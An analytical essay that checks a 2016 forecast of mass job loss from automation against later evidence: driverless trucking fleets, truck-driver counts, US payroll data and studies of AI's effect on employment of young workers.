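Driverless cars arrived before driverless trucks, the reverse of what Stern expected. Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had more than 2,000 cars by late 2025. Stern's reasoning about business decisions still partly holds, since a company rather than families bought those cars. But a profitable use can still take longer to develop if the engineering is harder. A loaded truck at highway speed needs a long distance to stop, so its sensors have to detect objects much further ahead.

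Aurora, which had taken over what remained of Uber's self-driving unit, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. A couple of weeks later, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Trucking Dive attributed the request to Paccar's concern over prototype parts. By April 2026, Aurora had recorded 370,000 "driverless" miles, nearly all of them after the observers returned. The observers were not there to drive, so these miles are good evidence about the software. They are almost no evidence about savings on wages, because Aurora still had to pay someone to sit in each truck.

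Aurora got round the problem by buying trucks from another manufacturer, International, and having a contractor convert them. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that it launched these in July 2026 with nobody behind the wheel, and that its network then had 10 driverless routes across the southern states. The fleet was still tiny. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports five trucks in regular service in the autumn of 2025 and ten in December, before the company cut back to prepare for the new model. On 29 July 2026 its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that 25 trucks were in operation, only "a handful" of them the new type, and that he expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. In the second quarter the company took in $2 million and lost $270 million.

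Its closest rival is Kodiak. At the end of June, Kodiak had 35 trucks running with no one in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). It had 10 there in late 2025. The service began by carrying sand to oil wells on private roads, which is much easier than sharing a motorway. Kodiak planned to start long-haul service by the end of 2026. In August, it judged its safety case, the body of evidence that the trucks can operate safely, to be 93 percent complete. Volvo plans to begin driverless operations with Aurora's system in early 2027.

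Regulation has probably held the industry back less than engineering, because Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017. California, which has the country's busiest ports, was the major exception. It issued no permits to test heavy autonomous trucks until August 2026, when Aurora and Kodiak received the first ones. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reported that the permits came days after the Teamsters, the main truckers' union, sued to have the rules repealed. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed two bills that would have required a human in every heavy truck. Companies in California had to wait for a public debate, although Stern had said that business would not.

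### Driver employment since 2016

The number of heavy truck drivers has risen since Stern made his forecast. The occupational profile *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*, which reproduces the government's figures, gives 2,062,040 for May 2025. That is about 358,000, or 21 percent, more than in May 2016. Part of the rise may come from a change in definition, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* includes tow-truck drivers and the 2016 description does not mention them. However, there are too few tow-truck drivers to explain most of the increase. Median pay rose 42 percent, from $41,340 to $58,640, while consumer prices rose by about a third.

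This count is little evidence about the effect of driverless trucks, since it dates from the month after Aurora's launch. The rise reflects demand for freight, especially during the pandemic, when Americans bought more goods. The industry lost many jobs in the slump that followed, and the collapse of a single carrier, Yellow, eliminated about 30,000 in 2023. FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs up year over year for first time since 2023* reported that May 2025 was the first month in two years in which the industry employed more people than a year earlier. Someone who saw only the decline could have mistaken it for an effect of automation.

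Licensing rules could create the same confusion. In September 2025 the federal government restricted commercial licences for many immigrants who are not permanent residents, and estimated that about 194,000 drivers would eventually have to leave the market. A court suspended the rule that November, and the government issued a final version in February 2026. If the number of drivers falls over the next few years, the rule is a much more likely cause than a few dozen driverless trucks. Wages may help distinguish the two causes, because a shortage of licensed drivers should raise wages, while replacing drivers with software should lower them.

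The trucking industry had 1,471,300 employees of all kinds in October 2026, 5,000 more than in July, according to a preliminary count by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The industry employs a little under half of all heavy truck drivers, and the rest work for retailers, builders and other companies with their own fleets. The bureau's *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projected that the occupation would grow by 4 percent, or 89,300 jobs, between 2022 and 2032, and the bureau's projection to 2034 has the same growth rate. These projections are based largely on past trends, so they would not anticipate a sudden increase in the use of driverless trucks.

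### When the losses would show

In mid-2026 Aurora and Kodiak together had about 60 trucks in service, including those with observers. A driverless truck can do the work of more than one person, because federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest. Aurora reported that its trucks for one customer were running at a rate of 225,000 miles a year, while a solo long-haul driver covers perhaps 100,000. At 2.25 drivers per truck, the 60 trucks did the work of at most 135 people, or one in every 15,000 heavy truck drivers.

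A loss of that size would be too small to show up in the official count. The count's standard error was 0.6 percent in 2016, and a similar error today would give a margin of about 24,000 drivers either way. Even if nothing else changed, driverless trucks would have to replace at least that many drivers before the effect was clear in the count. If the fleet starts from the 200 trucks that Aurora planned for the end of 2026 and grows by a factor of *r* every year, it reaches *N* trucks after ln(*N*/200) / ln(*r*) years.

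| Drivers replaced | Trucks needed | Year reached if the fleet doubles annually | Year reached if it triples annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 (margin of error) | 11,000 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 294,000 (Viscelli's estimate) | 131,000 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 2 million (low end of Stern's assumption) | 890,000 | 2039 | 2034 |

The last row can't be reached on the faster schedule, because American companies buy only about 250,000 new heavy trucks even in a good year. The first row could come sooner than the table suggests. Aurora's contractor is preparing to convert 1,000 trucks a year, Volvo plans to build hundreds in 2027, and the carrier Hirschbach has signed a preliminary agreement for 500. If all of this happened on time, the fleet would grow several times over in 2027 alone. But Aurora once planned to launch in 2023, and most of its former competitors never launched.

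Even then, few drivers might be laid off at first. About 240,000 heavy-truck jobs come open each year, mostly because people retire or change occupation, so carriers could absorb a loss of 24,000 jobs by hiring a tenth fewer drivers for one year. The earliest sign would probably be a drop in hiring for long-haul routes such as Dallas to Houston, well before the national number of drivers changed.

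## US employment since 2016 and the effect of AI

The United States has about 15 million more jobs than when Stern published his book. The latest figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on 4 December. Each month, the bureau asks employers how many people are on their payrolls and, in a separate survey, asks households who is working or looking for work.

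| | June 2016 | February 2020, before the pandemic | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll jobs | 144 million | 152 million | about 159 million |
| Unemployment rate | 4.9% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Share of everyone 16 and over with a job | 59.7% | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| Prime-age employment rate | about 78% | 80.5% | about 80.6% (2025 average) |

The payroll figure for 2026 is the late 2025 level plus the past year's reported gains. The prime-age employment rate, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, is probably the fairest test of Stern's forecast because it leaves out most students and retirees. By 2025 it had returned to its pre-pandemic level. The share of everyone over 16 with a job is slightly lower than in 2016, mainly because more Americans have retired.

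The past year has been weaker for employment than the unemployment rate suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous 12 months, a third of the 200,000 a month that Bernstein cited against Stern in 2017. Unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent over the year because the labour force shrank by a million, while the number of people working fell by about 120,000. Discouragement explains little of this, since only 328,000 people said in the survey that they had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them. Economists found the jobs report confusing, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

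### Forecasts that have fallen due

Stern told Illing in October 2016 that 5 million jobs could disappear by the end of the decade. Payrolls grew by about 7 million between then and December 2019. By December 2020, which some count as the end of the decade, they were about 2.5 million lower than when he spoke, because of the pandemic. Employers had cut 22 million jobs in two months because customers stayed at home and governments closed businesses. Payrolls had fully recovered by mid-2022, which would not have happened if machines had taken over the work.

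If Stern meant displacement, nobody can check the forecast, because no official survey records how many job losses are due to technology. American employers laid off or discharged about 1.8 million people in an ordinary month of the late 2010s, so losses of all kinds reached 5 million in about three months. The World Economic Forum's estimate, his probable source, is no easier to test, because it covered 15 economies up to 2020, when the International Labour Organization put worldwide losses at 114 million jobs.

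Stern also said Boston Consulting Group expected up to a quarter of jobs to disappear by 2025. A loss of that size would have left the US with 108 million payroll jobs, but it ended 2025 with about 158 million. The firm's projection was actually about American factories, which employ slightly more people than in mid-2016, though employment figures don't measure how many tasks the factories' robots do.

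Stern read the Oxford study as saying that 47 percent of jobs would be lost by 2033. In the debate with Furman he gave a period of 20 years, which ends in 2037. Neither date has passed. His book gives no date for its forecast of "tens of millions", so there is no year by which it must have come true.

### Whether high-risk occupations shrank

A forecast for 2033 should be partly testable before then. If Frey and Osborne ranked occupations correctly, and companies were replacing workers with machines, the occupations at higher risk of automation should have grown more slowly than the others or shrunk.

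Georgieff and Milanez tested this for 38 groups of occupations in 21 countries, comparing the riskier half of occupations with the safer half. They used the OECD's risk estimates, which put 14 percent of jobs at high risk. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises their results. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, used Frey and Osborne's scores for 701 American occupations.

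In the Monthly Labor Review in 2022, Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined what had happened to 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples, including truck drivers, lawyers, cashiers and fast-food workers. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the newest of the four tests and covers 70 occupations. It is the only one that covers any period after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

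| Test | Period | Riskier occupations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 2012–19 | +6% | +18% in the safer half |
| Coelli and Borland | 2013–18 | +7.4% | +10.9% in all others |
| Handel | 2008–18 | +7.5% | +6.6% for all jobs |
| Broady and colleagues | 2019–24 | −3% | −6% at moderate risk, +8% at low risk |

In three of the four tests, riskier occupations did worse than safer ones, so the rankings have some predictive value. But before 2019 the risky occupations were still growing as a group. OECD figures show that countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, perhaps because automation made their companies more productive and lower prices increased demand.

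Coelli and Borland found that occupations with higher risk scores grew more slowly, but most of the difference disappeared once they separated routine office work from everything else. The scores may therefore not have been what predicted the slower growth. Routine office jobs grew by about 1 percent in five years, while the other kinds grew by 11 or 12 percent, and economists knew long before Frey and Osborne that computers were eroding routine office work. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from ITIF, a think tank generally favourable to technology, reports a correlation of 0.26 between the risk scores and job losses from 2013 to 2021, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, one of the occupations with the highest scores, grew by 16 percent.

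Broady and colleagues found a more worrying decline, but their figure is a simple average that gives tiny occupations the same weight as huge ones. The high-risk group includes fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131 percent. Without them, the group's average change would be about −6 percent instead of −3. The 70 occupations also come from lists of those most and least suited to Microsoft's AI assistant, so they are not a cross-section of the economy. Employment in the most suited occupations grew by 4 percent over the period, while employment in the least suited fell slightly.

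Handel's cases show how easy it is to misidentify the cause of job losses. The number of telemarketers halved between 2008 and 2018, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics mostly blamed "do not call" registries and caller ID. The number of computer programmers fell by 41 percent, which the bureau attributed largely to offshoring.

### The office workers Stern named

Of the office occupations Stern named, only bookkeeping has shrunk, according to official estimates that include the self-employed. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from about 1.7 million in 2016 to about 1.6 million in 2024. Over the same period, the number of accountants and auditors rose from 1.4 million to almost 1.6 million, and the number of real-estate brokers and agents rose from 444,000 to more than half a million. The number of financial analysts rose from 296,000 to roughly 400,000, although the category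 now includes some risk specialists. The number of personal financial advisers, who are close to what Stern called financial agents, rose by 29 percent between 2019 and 2024, according to Broady and colleagues.

These counts end in 2024, before AI systems could do much of this work without supervision. Since May 2025, employment in finance, insurance and real estate has fallen by 129,000, or a little over 1 percent. That could be an early effect of AI, but high interest rates also reduce mortgage lending and house sales. The monthly figures cover whole industries, so they can't show whether analysts or bank tellers lost their jobs.

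### The productivity objection

Economists who disagreed with Stern also pointed to labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. If machines were rapidly replacing workers, companies would be producing the same output with fewer hours of work, and productivity would be rising fast. When Stern published his book, it was hardly rising.

The amount of work an economy needs is its output divided by its productivity. If output grows by 2 percent a year, productivity must grow by about 5.3 percent a year to eliminate a quarter of all work between 2016 and 2025, or 47 percent over 20 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that productivity in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, which is much faster growth than in 2016 but well below that rate.

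Stern replied that nobody knows the future. He was right that slow productivity growth in 2016 did not rule out fast growth in 2030. But the objection was mainly to his claim that the disruption had already begun, and his reply does not address that claim.

Stern could have given a better answer, which is that displaced workers who move into less productive jobs, such as deliveries or care work, pull down average national productivity and can hide rapid automation elsewhere. This would fit his forecast that people would have work but not reliable jobs or incomes, though it would not support his forecast of far fewer jobs, because those workers would still be employed. If a country loses jobs without becoming more productive, it produces less and is in a recession.

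The current figures are also consistent with automation that has only just begun. If AI eliminated 1 percent of the country's working hours in a year without reducing output, productivity growth would be about one percentage point higher than otherwise, which is within its normal range of variation.

### Evidence that AI has begun to reduce employment

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, updated their August 2025 study. They used data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over, and followed employment in each group by age.

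Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it as an aid.

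The same data show no gap for experienced workers and no widespread job losses. Employment grew by 6 percent across the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for remote work and for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates. It shrinks when they allow for the education that occupations require. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT was released, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. The 19 percent figure also compares two groups, so a graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer widens the gap by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other, even though nobody is out of work.

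That may be why *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found so little effect. The paper used the government's household survey to look for a jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, when AI use at work had become common and a new class was looking for jobs. Unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. This method would detect a large rise in joblessness but would miss graduates who settled for worse jobs, and the survey includes too few recent graduates to detect a small effect reliably.

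Call centres are another likely place for early job losses. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that employment in the industry was shrinking worldwide after a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. Chatbots seem the most likely cause, but the timing alone doesn't rule out weaker demand or work moving between countries.

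Workers are also getting a smaller part of national income. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits had fallen below half of gross domestic income, from about 53 percent in 2016. This supports Stern's argument that output could grow without workers benefiting much, a possibility also taken seriously in a Bureau of Labor Statistics review of research. However, the share can fall while everyone has a job. It also falls when companies own more equipment that wears out quickly, such as the equipment in data centres, because gross income includes the cost of replacing it.

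Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, suggest that AI is affecting wages instead of jobs. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth after 2023 was weaker where workers used AI heavily, but they found no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that employment fell among young workers but base pay did not. The wage effect in the Apollo paper is strongest for the lowest-paid workers, who had received unusually large raises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so it may partly reflect the end of those raises.

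### What the occupational mix shows

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for AI's effect in the mix of occupations across the whole economy. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* describes its first report, from October 2025, by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee. They used a dissimilarity index, which measures how many workers would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If *s* is an occupation's share of all workers, the index is half the sum of the changes in *s*, ignoring whether they are up or down:

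*D* = ½ Σ |*s*(now) − *s*(then)|

The index measures change in the mix of occupations. If clerks fell from 10 to 8 percent of workers and nurses rose from 5 to 7 percent, with nothing else changing, it would be 2 percent. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, the mix changed slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, but this faster change began before the launch. The researchers who measured this described the labour market as broadly stable in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. An update in October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

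The index is good at detecting the collapse of a large occupation. It can't detect a loss of the same percentage of jobs in every occupation, because each occupation's share of all workers would stay the same. It also can't detect firms replacing three junior programmers with one senior one until programmers' share of all workers falls noticeably. Similarly, Friedman argues in *AI and Jobs* that official job categories can't capture changes in the work itself. The Yale results are therefore compatible with the payroll study, but they are strong evidence against mass displacement so far.

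### Interest rates, tariffs and immigration

Hiring across the economy has been weak for longer than AI can easily explain. After annual revisions, employers added only 181,000 jobs in 2025. *1m+ missing jobs*, an Axios article (Irwin and Brown, 2026), suggests that AI may be reducing hiring without raising unemployment. That fits the payroll study, but other causes would produce similar totals.

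The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring in technology and finance, where many of the jobs exposed to AI are. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the latest weakness to interest rates and inflation. But interest rates don't explain the gap among young workers well, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Since 2025, tariffs have raised costs for importers and manufacturers and made it harder for companies to plan. Tariffs could account for some of the weak hiring overall, but there is no obvious reason they would hurt a 23-year-old programmer more than a 45-year-old one.

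Immigration policy probably matters more for the totals. With fewer people arriving, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady, and both payroll growth and the labour force slow. This pattern fits the past year better than mass displacement does, since displacement would normally raise unemployment. Immigration policy is not a complete explanation either, because a shortage of workers should raise wages, and average hourly earnings grew by only 3.0 percent over the year to November.

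### Early or wrong

Someone defending Stern could say that he was wrong about the dates and the machines but right about the direction. In 2016 no computer could write a usable program or financial report from a plain request, and now many can. Stern expected office workers to be affected when Frey and Osborne thought writers and editors were among the safest workers. Companies have only recently begun to reorganise around AI, and the gap among young workers is still growing. Even Furman, a former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, now estimates that about 10 people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes. On this view, the years before 2023 provide little evidence about Stern's forecast because the technology that could fulfil it did not exist yet.

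Stern said in 2016 that the change was already under way and named the technologies he had in mind, so defending his forecast by pointing to a different technology that arrived six years later concedes much of the case against him. The economy has also added about 15 million jobs since then, when he expected it to have far fewer. For 20 million jobs, the low end of "tens of millions", to disappear by the end of 2033, employers would have to cut about 235,000 more jobs than they create every month from now on. That would still leave only about 5 million fewer jobs than in mid-2016. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects AI to cause serious and often unpleasant disruption without persistent mass unemployment. That is consistent with Stern's milder statements but not with his prediction that there would not be enough work.
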